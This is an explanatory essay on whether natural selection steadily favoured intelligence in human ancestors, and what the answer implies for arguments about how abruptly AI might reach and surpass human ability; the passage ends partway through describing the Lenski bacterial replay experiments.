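# Was evolution aiming at human intelligence, and what does the answer mean for AI forecasts?

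## What is the argument from human evolution to AI?

Human evolution is the only known case in which a process without a designer produced minds able to do science and build machines. Some AI forecasters infer from this that engineers can build such minds too. Others note how quickly one line of apes came to dominate the planet and infer that machines could pass through the same range of ability just as abruptly. Both inferences depend on what natural selection was favouring in the ancestors of modern humans.

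### Natural selection, fitness and selection pressure

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences help their bearers leave more offspring. These helpful differences then become more common with each generation, without any plan. This process raises what biologists call fitness, an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Strength, health and cleverness affect selection only so far as they change fitness.

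Selection pressure is how much a trait affects fitness in a given environment at a given time. Good eyes help a fish in a clear river feed and escape predators. In a dark cave the same eyes are useless but still use energy, and several populations of cave fish have lost theirs. So the pressure on a trait can weaken, strengthen or reverse when the environment changes, even if the trait stays the same.

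Selection is also slow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the standard formulas. (Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is the main author of the argument that follows.) If a mutation gives its bearers a fitness of 1 + s, where the population average is 1, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of half a million therefore has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone and needs 875 generations to do so, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25. Selection favors a mutation only for its present advantage, however useful it would be to descendants a million years later.

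### From the common ancestor to industry

Biologists use "hominin" for any member of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage. AI writers often use "hominid" to mean the same thing. The dates below are approximate, and the oldest are the least certain.

| Event | When | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 to 7 million years ago | about 400 cm³, as in living chimpanzees |
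| *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking hominin | from about 4 million years ago | about 450 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | from nearly 2 million years ago | 550 to 1,100 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | from about 300,000 years ago | about 1,350 cm³ |
| Farming | from about 11,000 years ago | no larger |
| Industry | from about 250 years ago | no larger |

Brain volume tripled over about four million years. According to the textbook account in Macmillan's *Evolution of the Human Brain and Behavior*, *Australopithecus* had a brain the size of a living ape's, and the brain size of *Homo erectus* already overlapped the modern range. *A natural history of the human mind* (Sherwood, Subiaul and Zawidzki, 2008) describes a substantial change in the brain's organisation as well.

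The table shows two accelerations that are easy to confuse. Brains grew over millions of years, but human power over the rest of the world grew mostly in the last ten thousand, after brains had stopped growing. Tom Davidson, in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, notes that the growth of world output sped up greatly over those ten thousand years. If the time since the split were one day, farming would begin about two and a half minutes before midnight and industry about three seconds before.

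### Two forecasts from one history

One forecast is that AI can reach human ability, though it does not specify how quickly. Blind selection produced human minds, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce something comparable. Yudkowsky argues that the task should be no harder for them than it was for evolution.

The other forecast is about the pace of AI progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls the argument for it "hominid variation." Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) says that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, yet the evolutionary distance between them is small. Evolution therefore seems to have produced a sudden leap in results somewhere near the human level, and AI research might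 do the same.

Such a leap in AI is usually called a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transformative ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, with slow ones taking decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff, gave a different and more testable definition. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

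"Slow" here still means much faster than the world economy has ever grown. At its recent rate of around 3% a year, world output takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years needs about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come near. Christiano's test is whether a period of extraordinary growth comes before the explosive one and gives people some warning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied the same test to estimates of past world output, checking whether every doubling followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, and probably had not doubled in the previous 24,000 years. Estimates for such early dates are sparse, so this is weak evidence,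 but it suggests that the arrival of farming would fail a test for slow takeoff even though it took thousands of years.

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure far above what its past trend predicted. AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the old rate. Computer chess jumped by a bit more than five years' worth in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years' worth seem to be rare in the history of technology; AI Impacts had verified about five.

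Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve. Someone who accepts the evolutionary argument may be predicting a break or only a very steep slope, and the two predictions require different evidence.

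### The argument, premise by premise

The earliest well-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's blog post *Surprised by Brains* (2008), now a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) The post is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans and have never seen intelligence. The Skeptic argues that hominids and chimpanzees share 95% of their genome and nearly all of their evolutionary history, so chimpanzees should do 95% as well as hominids at anything hominids do with ideas. The Believer answers that there might be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity", so that a few million years could be enough for hominids to leave chimpanzees behind for good, as they did.

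Spelled out, with the help of the longer 2013 paper, the argument needs five premises:

1. Humans far outdo chimpanzees and earlier hominins at the things that give a species control over its surroundings.
2. Only a small amount of evolution separates them.
3. The difference in results comes mainly from a difference in the intelligence of individuals.
4. Natural selection was favouring intelligence all along, at a more or less steady strength.
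5. AI development is enough like evolution for the pattern to carry over.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans outdo chimpanzees. As evidence that the evolutionary distance between them is small, Yudkowsky points out that the human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with many small adjustments. The paper puts the scaling at fourfold, a little more than the volumes in the table give. There was little time for more change, since only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. When one mutation is useful only once another has become common, the two must spread in sequence. At 875 generations each, fewer than 300 such mutations could have spread one after another, though any number of independent mutations could have spread at the same time.

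A later version of this argument is about thresholds. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares the brain to a pile of uranium. Adding a little uranium can raise the number of neutrons that each neutron releases from just below one, where the reaction dies out, to just above one, where it runs away. On this view, the brains of human ancestors also changed gradually, yet a giant gap in ability opened. The supplement acknowledges that nobody knows what the threshold was, and suggests communication, abstract thought or a mixture of factors as possibilities. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether AI has yet to cross a similar threshold, has already crossed one, or has none to cross.

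The claim that individual intelligence explains the gap is more contestable, and Yudkowsky argues both sides at length. People reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but there are far more people than chimpanzees, and people can pass on what they learn. Some of the achievement may therefore be due to population size, speech and writing rather than to individual brains. On the other side, he suggests that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would still never understand linear algebra. This thought experiment makes it plausible that individual intelligence was necessary, but it doesn't show how much of the gap individual intelligence explains.

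The economist Robin Hanson, replying to the 2008 post, raised a separate difficulty with the step from evolution to AI. Useful genes could not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, so the lineage that got them first kept the advantage. But human inventions spread through imitation and talk, which has limited how far any one group can pull ahead. Hanson's objection bears mostly on whether a single AI project would leave the others behind. AI as a whole could still improve suddenly, with every developer sharing in the gains.

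### Where steady selection comes in

The premise of steady selection is the one that assumes evolution was, in the loose sense, aiming at intelligence. The argument needs this premise because the amount of selection for intelligence depends on the strength of the pressure as well as on the number of years. The premise often goes unstated because the argument sounds complete without it. Much changed in little time, which seems enough to conclude that a small improvement has large effects.

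Yudkowsky reads the fossil and archaeological record as showing that hominin ability rose at a steady or somewhat increasing rate. For example, he compares the 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million from *erectus* to *sapiens*. If improvements had been getting steadily harder to find, the later step should have taken far longer. He then imagines "folding in" the curve, so that the improving mind does the work that selection used to do from outside, which should lead to explosive growth.

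A toy model shows how strongly the growth of intelligence depends on the returns to optimisation. Let I be intelligence and W the total optimisation, by selection or by engineers, that has gone into it. Suppose first that the two rise in proportion, so that I = W in suitable units. Under constant outside pressure, intelligence then grows linearly. If the mind does its own optimising, W grows at a rate equal to I, so dI/dt = I and growth is exponential. Now suppose that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that I = ln W. If W still grows at a rate equal to I, then dI/dt = I/W = I·e^(−I), and progress soon becomes very slow.

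The fossil record shows how ability changed over time. It shows how ability changed with W only if the selection pressure was constant. If, for example, the two intervals brought equal gains but the pressure on intelligence was ten times stronger after *erectus*, the later gain would have taken 18 units of selection, more than five times the 3.2 units for the earlier one. Returns would have diminished sharply, and the fossils would look the same. The threshold version has the same weakness, since a late rise in pressure would explain the sudden human lead without any threshold in the nature of minds.

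Yudkowsky concedes much of this. In the 2013 paper, he says that selection on hominin brains almost certainly did intensify, because rivalry between humans depends on brains far more than rivalry between scorpions does. He adds that the record therefore cannot firmly establish that improvements were getting *easier* to find. He claimed discontinuous returns in the 2008 dialogue, but in the paper he claims only that there is no sign of diminishing returns.

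Two arguments support the modest claim. The first is based on the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had stopped helping hominins have more offspring, their brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. Their brains grew instead, which shows that extra thinking kept helping. It doesn't show why, because a change in climate, diet or social life that made intelligence more useful would also have enlarged brains.

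The other argument is that a mutation with a tiny fitness advantage almost never spreads, so each step toward human intelligence must have brought a fair-sized benefit. But that benefit is measured in offspring, and stronger selection pressure on intelligence means, by definition, more offspring for the same gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky allows for this in the case of runaway sexual selection, where everyone prefers the slightly cleverer mate, but he regards diminishing returns as a strained reading of the record overall. If selection pressure rose as much as he considers possible, that reading is less strained than he suggests.

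Proponents do not claim that selection favoured every ability humans now have. MIRI's *The Problem* states that evolution did not optimise human brains for scientific work, and concludes that there is plenty of room above the human level. So the argument requires that selection steadily favoured something more general, with scientific ability as a side effect. AI Impacts doubts even this, arguing that selection was improving the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and that humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominins at this. Christiano goes further, replying that humans pulled ahead suddenly because selection had not been favouring what made them dominant. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing-selection-pressures argument.

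## Can evolution aim at anything?

People who say that evolution was progressing toward intelligence may mean any of four things: that a mind intended the result, that life has a built-in tendency to produce it, that selection steadily favoured it, or that it was a likely outcome. Any one of these could be true while the other three are false, though they are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden leap requires only the claim about selection, which Christiano denies.

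| Claim | What it means | How it could be true alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A mind meant intelligence to evolve | A creator hoped for intelligent life but left it to chance, and the odds were poor |
| Built-in tendency | Inherited changes lean toward intelligence for internal reasons, whether or not it helps | Mutations for larger brains arise unusually often, but selection works against them and few lineages get far |
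| Steady selection | For a long time, more intelligent individuals had more offspring because of their intelligence | Intelligence paid off in one lineage in every generation, but that lineage was very lucky to survive |
| Probability | Most reruns of the Earth's history would produce intelligence | Lineages wander without any bias, and there are so many that one of them gets there |

Selection can produce a result that nobody intended at the start, even when people do the selecting. Darwin remarked that whoever first kept a pigeon with a slightly enlarged gullet never dreamed of creating the pouter, a breed with a huge inflatable crop. The pouter emerged because generations of breeders favoured the trait.

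### Guided variation

Darwin's theory left room for intention because selection can only sort differences that already exist, and Darwin did not know what caused them. Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and Darwin's main supporter in the United States, suggested that God caused them. Selection would still work just as Darwin described, but God would have led variation along beneficial lines, much as a farmer leads a stream through irrigation channels.

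Darwin addressed this question in 1868, at the end of a book on domesticated animals and plants. He compared selection to an architect who builds a house from uncut stones at the foot of a cliff, using wedge-shaped ones for the arches and flat ones for the roof. Natural laws determined the shape of every stone, but hardly anyone would say that the Creator shaped them for the builder's sake. Darwin argued that if God did not make pigeons vary so that fanciers could breed pouters, or dogs vary so that men could breed bulldogs for sport, we have no reason to think that God directed variation in wild species. His reason was that wild and domestic variations are of the same kind and come from the same laws. He added that if God had ordained every variation in advance, the many harmful ones would be superfluous.

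Gray conceded most of this. In a letter to Darwin, *From Asa Gray 25 May 1868*, he called the stone-house argument "unanswerable in substance" and admitted that the idea of design must rest mostly on faith, though also on the accumulation of adaptations. Darwin called himself "bewildered" in an 1860 letter, quoted in the Butterflies and Wheels blog post *Darwin Writes to Asa Gray*. He could not believe that a kind God had designed wasps whose young feed inside living caterpillars, yet he could not be content to see the universe as the work of brute force. His stone-house argument counts against specially ordered variations, but not against a creator who merely foresaw what natural laws would produce. Darwin left that problem alone, calling it as insoluble as free will and predestination.

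Mutations have causes, and some are more likely than others, but biologists now call them random because a mutation's chance of happening doesn't depend on whether it would help. Fruit flies that live on food laced with alcohol, for example, do not get more mutations for alcohol tolerance. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg tested this in bacteria. They grew colonies on a dish without antibiotic, pressed velvet onto it, and stamped the same pattern of colonies onto several dishes that contained the antibiotic. Resistant colonies appeared in the same places on each dish, so the resistant mutants must have existed before they met the drug. Most biologists take this experiment to refute guided mutation. Starving microbes do mutate faster, but Sober's *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* argues that this is no evidence of guidance, because a higher rate produces more mutations of every kind,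 while guidance would make helpful ones in particular more common.

The same philosopher, Elliott Sober, has also argued that such experiments cannot exclude guidance altogether. Sober (2011), in *Evolution without naturalism*, holds that evolutionary theory is compatible both with a God who only sets the world going and with one who intervenes. He explained why in a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who published it as *Elliott Sober responds to my challenge* (2012) on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Sober's reason is that a theory can be true without including every cause. It is true that a fair coin lands heads half the time, even though other factors, such as the force of the throw, help to settle each toss. Evolutionary theory likewise gives probabilities for mutations and leaves open whether hidden causes lie behind individual ones. Sober does not believe that supernatural causes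 affect mutations, but he argues that evolutionary theory cannot settle the question and that believers are mistaken if they think the theory forces them into atheism.

Coyne's reply, *Elliott Sober argues again that God might have caused mutations* (2012), accepts the logic of Sober's argument but gives five reasons why it is a waste of time. Coyne says that there is no evidence for a God who intervenes, that experiments rule out anything more than rare guidance, and that it is unclear why a God would guide mutations instead of just making new species. He adds that the same reasoning would protect a God who fixes coin tosses at football games, and that the absence of evidence does make guidance less probable wherever we should expect to find evidence. Sober had already agreed that his argument covers gambling devices, but he saw no comparable public confusion about them. He also considers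 the point about absent evidence a philosophical thesis, not part of evolutionary theory. Philosophers still debate the question. Bergmann (2025), in *Could Darwinian Natural Selection Be Divinely Guided?*, defends the view that God could have intended humans even though random mutation played a crucial part in producing them.

Sober and Coyne disagree less than they appear to in their exchange. Both think that rare guidance of mutations is possible and that nobody has found any sign of it. Guidance too rare to detect would not change any measured mutation rate, so biologists can safely ignore it. But such guidance would matter to the forecast that AI can reach human ability, because that forecast starts from the claim that a blind process produced human minds. No experiment could check each mutation in human ancestry, so that claim relies on the ordinary scientific practice of leaving out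 causes for which there is no evidence.

### Built-in tendencies

Scientists once took seriously the idea that life naturally tends to evolve in a particular direction. Wilhelm Haacke named it orthogenesis in 1893, from the Greek for "straight" and "origin", and Theodor Eimer, who studied butterfly colours, soon popularised the word. In its strong form, the theory held that internal factors push variation toward a fixed goal and that selection cannot stop them. The botanist Carl Nägeli believed in an "inner perfecting principle", while Eimer was a materialist who wanted a physical explanation. Many palaeontologists liked the idea because it seemed to fit their fossils. Horses, for example, appeared to have evolved in a straight line from small animals with several toes to large ones with a single hoof. Other trends looked useless, or even seemed to drive a lineage to extinction, which is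 hard to explain if only helpful changes spread.

Biologists gave up orthogenesis for several reasons. Genetics supplied the account of variation that Darwin had lacked, and nobody found a mechanism that would bias mutations toward a goal. In the 1930s and 1940s the modern synthesis, which joined genetics to natural selection mathematically, showed that small undirected mutations were enough to explain evolution. Selection can produce a long straight trend without any inner force if the environment keeps favouring the same change. Further fossils also showed that the horse's lineage had branched many times and that many of the branches had died out. In 1948 the biologist Ernst Mayr dismissed the word "orthogenesis" as implying "some supernatural force".

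That was unfair to the materialists, and a weaker, related idea has survived. Some mutations arise more often than others for chemical reasons. When several would be equally useful, the common ones are more likely to spread first, so variation can bias evolution slightly, though the bias doesn't depend on what it leads to.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought evolution had both a built-in tendency and an intention behind it. He was a French Jesuit and a working palaeontologist who accepted that humans had evolved. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter organises itself into ever more complex forms, that consciousness rises with complexity, and that the process is converging on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson called the spiritual part doubletalk. Biologists can test part of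 Teilhard's view by measuring whether complexity has risen and whether lineages tend to become more complex. No measurement could show that the rise has a destination, because the fossils would look the same without one.

### Why selection has no foresight

Organisms have goals of a sort. A swallow flies south for the winter, and a fertilised egg becomes a chicken. Mayr called such processes "teleonomic" because they owe their goal-directedness to a program, such as the information in DNA or in a nervous system. The program exists before the process starts and specifies how it should end. He distinguished these processes from those that reach an end merely by physical law, as a river reaches the sea. On his account evolution is not teleonomic, because selection has built many programs but none that specifies what a species will become.

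For selection to have given evolution an aim, there would need to be a population of evolving worlds, with some leaving more descendants than others. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute about the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps to keep the Earth habitable. Hermida and Okasha, two of the contributors whose work it introduces, object that a planet-wide trait can be an adaptation only if selection has acted on a population of variants, and there is only one biosphere. Another contributor, Doolittle, replies that selection might favour whatever lasts longest, even among things that don't reproduce. Even if he is right, selection for lasting need not produce intelligence, since bacteria have lasted very well without it.

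Within a species, selection acts only on present advantage. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a mutation, helpful or harmful, will spread to everyone in a population. Suppose two mutations together would make a much better brain, but the first alone reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%. In a population of 100, one new copy of the first mutation has about one chance in 2,700 of spreading to everyone, against one in 200 for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 10,000, its chance is effectively zero. The benefit of having both mutations is not part of the formula. The pair can still succeed by luck, if the second mutation happens to arise in one of the few carriers of the first.

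Traits that look like preparation usually had an earlier use. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or helped them attract mates, before any dinosaur flew.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes two things people mean when they say that selection favoured a trait. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it are fitter, on average, than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red marbles fall through. The toy selects for roundness, and there is selection of redness only because the round marbles happen to be red. One could test this by adding a green round marble,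 which would fall through, or a red square one, which would not.

The redness of blood is a natural example of a by-product, a trait that changes because it is tied to another trait under selection. Animals that carried oxygen well had more offspring, and haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in vertebrates, is red.

Sober was answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that talk of selection *for* a trait needs either a Mother Nature who chooses or general laws such as "being big is fitter than being small", and that neither exists. Sober agrees that there is no Mother Nature but replies that ordinary causes are enough, as the toy shows. Fodor's laws fail because they leave out the environment. R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio provides a better example of a law. If animals mate at random and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there will be selection for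 parents who produce equal numbers of each rather than more daughters.

Sober's reply casts doubt on the premise of steady selection. There is no law that intelligence raises fitness, just as there is none that size does, so selection pressure on intelligence could have changed as hominins' way of life changed. Even an unbroken rise in intelligence could have been selection *of* intelligence, which accompanied some other trait that raised fitness.

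### How selection on one trait moves another

A simple formula, the breeder's equation, predicts how far selection will shift the average of a trait in one generation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the gap between the average of the individuals that become parents and the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If the population averages 100 on some trait, the parents average 110 and heritability is 0.4, the offspring should average 104. If heritability is zero, they should average 100 however strict the selection was.

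Russell Lande, an evolutionary biologist, extended the equation to several traits at once in 1979. For two traits it reads:

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Δz is the change in a trait's average over one generation. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the genetic variances of the two traits, which measure how much heritable variation selection can act on. G₁₂ is their genetic covariance, which measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise the other. Each β is a selection gradient, which measures how much fitness changes when that trait goes up by one unit and the other stays the same.

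Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5, and selection acts on trait 1 alone, with β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0. In one generation, trait 1 rises by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and trait 2 rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After 50 generations, if nothing else changes, trait 1 has risen by 10 and trait 2 by 5, although trait 2 made no difference to fitness.

Trait 2 can rise even if it lowers fitness. If selection acts against it with β₂ = −0.05, trait 1 gains 0.2 − 0.025 = 0.175 per generation, and trait 2 still gains 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Trait 2 stops rising only when β₂ reaches −0.1, half the strength of the selection on trait 1. So a trait such as a large brain could in principle grow without selection for it, even if it lowered fitness, but whether human brains did so has to be settled by evidence about brains.

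Selection differentials and selection gradients correspond roughly to Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* a trait. If the two traits are correlated, the parents will score above average on both, so S will also be positive for trait 2, which is selection *of* that trait. The gradient β is meant to measure selection *for* it, but does so only if the biologist has measured every trait that matters, because an unmeasured third trait could be driving both.

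By-product explanations are less convincing over very long periods, because G can change. If trait 2 reduces fitness, any mutation that raises trait 1 without raising trait 2 will have an advantage. Over thousands of generations such mutations should weaken the link, so a harmful by-product lasts only if the link is hard to break. The link between brain and body size is fairly loose. Larger species have larger brains, but *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* points out that domestication changed animals' body size clearly more than their brain size.

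### Trends without a push

A long rise in a trait does not prove that anything was pushing it up. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued this about complexity. Life began close to the lowest complexity possible for a living thing, which he called the "left wall", so it had room to expand only towards greater complexity. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts his comparison with a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement beside the wall of a bar. He cannot go through the wall, so he tends to end up farther from it.

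A small random walk shows the effect. Start 16 lineages at level 0, the lowest possible. At each step every lineage has an even chance of going up or down one level, except that a lineage at 0 that should go down stays where it is. The expected numbers are:

| Step | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
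| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

The highest occupied level and the average level both rise at every step, even though the coin is fair. Level 0 always holds at least as many lineages as any other level, much as bacteria remain the most common form of life while a few lineages have become complex. Anyone who followed only the most complex organism alive at each time would see steady progress.

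Biologists call this a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases are more likely than decreases throughout the range. If each lineage goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, the average after 1,000 steps is about 202, compared with about 25 for the fair coin. About one lineage in forty is at the bottom in the passive case, and practically none in the driven case.

Daniel McShea, a biologist who studies complexity, proposed three tests for telling the two apart:

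- The minimum test asks whether the lowest value has risen. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* uses it on the reasoning that a rising minimum probably means a driven trend.
- The ancestor–descendant test compares ancestors with their descendants and asks whether increases outnumber decreases, especially among lineages far from the wall.
- The subclade test picks out a smaller group whose ancestor was already far from the wall. If its members are spread evenly around that starting point, the wider trend was passive. If they too are mostly on the high side, something was pushing.

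These tests cannot identify the cause of a driven trend, which could be selection or a bias in mutation. Selection may also act strongly in every lineage during a passive trend, favouring larger values in some and smaller values in others, without producing an overall bias.

### What the tests have found

The evidence that evolution drives complexity upward across life as a whole is weak, partly because complexity is hard to measure. McShea reviewed the measurements in 1996 and found no support for a general trend. *Beyond the Second Law* argues that Gould's picture is also flawed, because it draws complexity as a single line with a wall at one end, while organisms can be complex in many ways.

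Narrower studies do find driven trends. The cyanobacteria study found one in the complexity of these photosynthetic bacteria's genome sequences. In mammals, *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* compared ancestors with descendants and found directional, sustained changes in the complexity of the backbone.

*Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* tested models of how complexity evolved in the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives. Neither a random walk, which represented Gould's drunkard, nor a long-term driven trend could explain the data. The models that fitted best had several optima, with complexity wandering around one favoured value for a time and then shifting to another. A biologist who looked only at the start and end of that history could easily mistake it for steady selection. The same could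 be true of intelligence in hominins, if what selection favoured changed along the way.

There has been a stronger test of the Marsh–Lartet rule, the claim that mammals' brains have tended to grow over time relative to their bodies. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, checked it with 1,504 records of brain and body mass from across the mammals. They first found that the relationship between brain and body mass is curved on a logarithmic scale, not straight as the usual formula assumes. Brain size changes about 44% less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Allowing for the curve made some older explanations unnecessary, including the idea that brains lag behind when bodies grow quickly.

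They then estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the mammal family tree and added up the change leading to each species. If the species with the most accumulated change also have the largest brains for their bodies, most of the change must have been upward. Mammals as a whole showed this pattern, but only because of three groups. The trend was clear in rodents, stronger in carnivores and strongest in primates, and there was no significant trend in the rest. In primates, brain mass increased on more than 80% of branches, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%.

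So mammals' brains have no general tendency to grow, which counts against an inner drive toward larger brains in mammals, let alone in all life. But primates have shown a driven trend toward larger brains. Venditti and colleagues attribute it to natural selection and think it began more than 55 million years ago. They don't know what started it, but suggest social life, diet, longer maternal care and hand-eye coordination as possible causes.

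The trend toward larger brains also has exceptions and depends on the measure. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* found that both absolute and relative brain size rose independently in every major group of primates. But in marmosets and mouse lemurs, brains later became smaller. Their bodies shrank proportionally more, so their brains grew relative to their bodies. A forecaster who wants to know whether selection favoured intelligence would have to decide whether to use absolute or relative brain size.

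Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed about 23 times faster on the human branch than the background rate for mammals. That is unusual but not unique. The branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African species, changed at about 21 times the background rate, and nobody expects that lineage to evolve human-like intelligence. The speed also doesn't show how strong the selection was. In Lande's equation, the change in a trait depends on the selection gradient, the trait's genetic variance and its genetic links to other traits, so more heritable variation, or strong selection on a trait linked to brain size, could also have produced a fast rate.

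## Was human-level intelligence a likely result or a lucky one?

Human-level intelligence could have been a fluke even if selection favoured larger brains in primates for 55 million years. Whether it was depends on how often it would appear if the same history ran again. Biologists debate this in terms of contingency (the dependence of an outcome on chance events or earlier history) and convergence (the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages).

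### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for luck in *Wonderful Life* (1989). The book describes the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from about 508 million years ago, many of them unlike anything alive today. Gould argued that nobody watching at the time could have guessed which lineages would last. One of the rarer animals was *Pikaia*, a small swimmer close to the ancestry of vertebrates. If its kin had died out, there would have been no fish, apes or people. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and replaying it a million times, and wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

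Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould never defined contingency and conflated two ideas. One is that an outcome may be unpredictable even from identical starting conditions. The other is that it may depend on what came before, so that a small early change alters it. Evolution has both features. Mutations arise by chance, and most helpful ones die out with their first few carriers. Those that survive affect which later mutations are useful. Biologists disagree about how often natural selection produces the same result despite such accidents of history.

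Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had described many of the Burgess Shale animals, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that selection usually does override them. Ernst Mayr and a colleague had counted about 40 separate origins of image-forming eyes, and Conway Morris collected many more cases of separate lineages arriving at the same design. He reasoned from these cases that only a few designs can work, and that evolution will find each of them given enough lineages and time. Since intelligence works, he concluded that something like a human was bound to appear.

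Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, adds examples from frogs and dinosaurs. The frogs of Madagascar and Asia separately evolved into burrowers, tree-dwellers and specialists in fast streams. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have a counterpart in South America but not in Asia. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs that include the ancestors of birds.

However, the frogs all belong to one group, and the dinosaurs were close relatives. Lineages that share genes and ways of developing tend to find the same solutions, and Blount and colleagues conclude that different outcomes become more likely the longer lineages have been apart. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both eat grubs that live in dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak, while the aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and hooks the grubs out with a thin finger.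 Convergences are also easy to list, while the times a lineage had the opportunity and did something else are hard to count. So Conway Morris has shown that evolution often repeats itself, but not that it would lead from the Burgess Shale to people again.

### Twelve replays in a laboratory

Gould regretted that nobody could run the experiment. But the biologist Richard Lenski had started a small version of it in 1988, with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one cell. Each population lives in its own flask of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations, about every 75 days, and can later thaw the bacteria and grow them again.

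The twelve populations have evolved in similar ways. All of them have larger cells, grow faster on glucose and are much fitter in these flasks than their ancestor. Many of the same genes have mutated in several populations, though rarely at the same spot. But half the populations have evolved much higher mutation rates, and small differences in fitness persist between populations.

The broth also contains citrate, the acid that makes oranges tart, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. Citrate helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one population's flask turned unusually cloudy because its bacteria had begun to feed on the citrate.

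Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the last one more likely. Zachary Blount thawed bacteria from many points in the population's past and let them evolve again. If the change had needed only one rare mutation, the ancestor should have been as likely to make it as any later generation.

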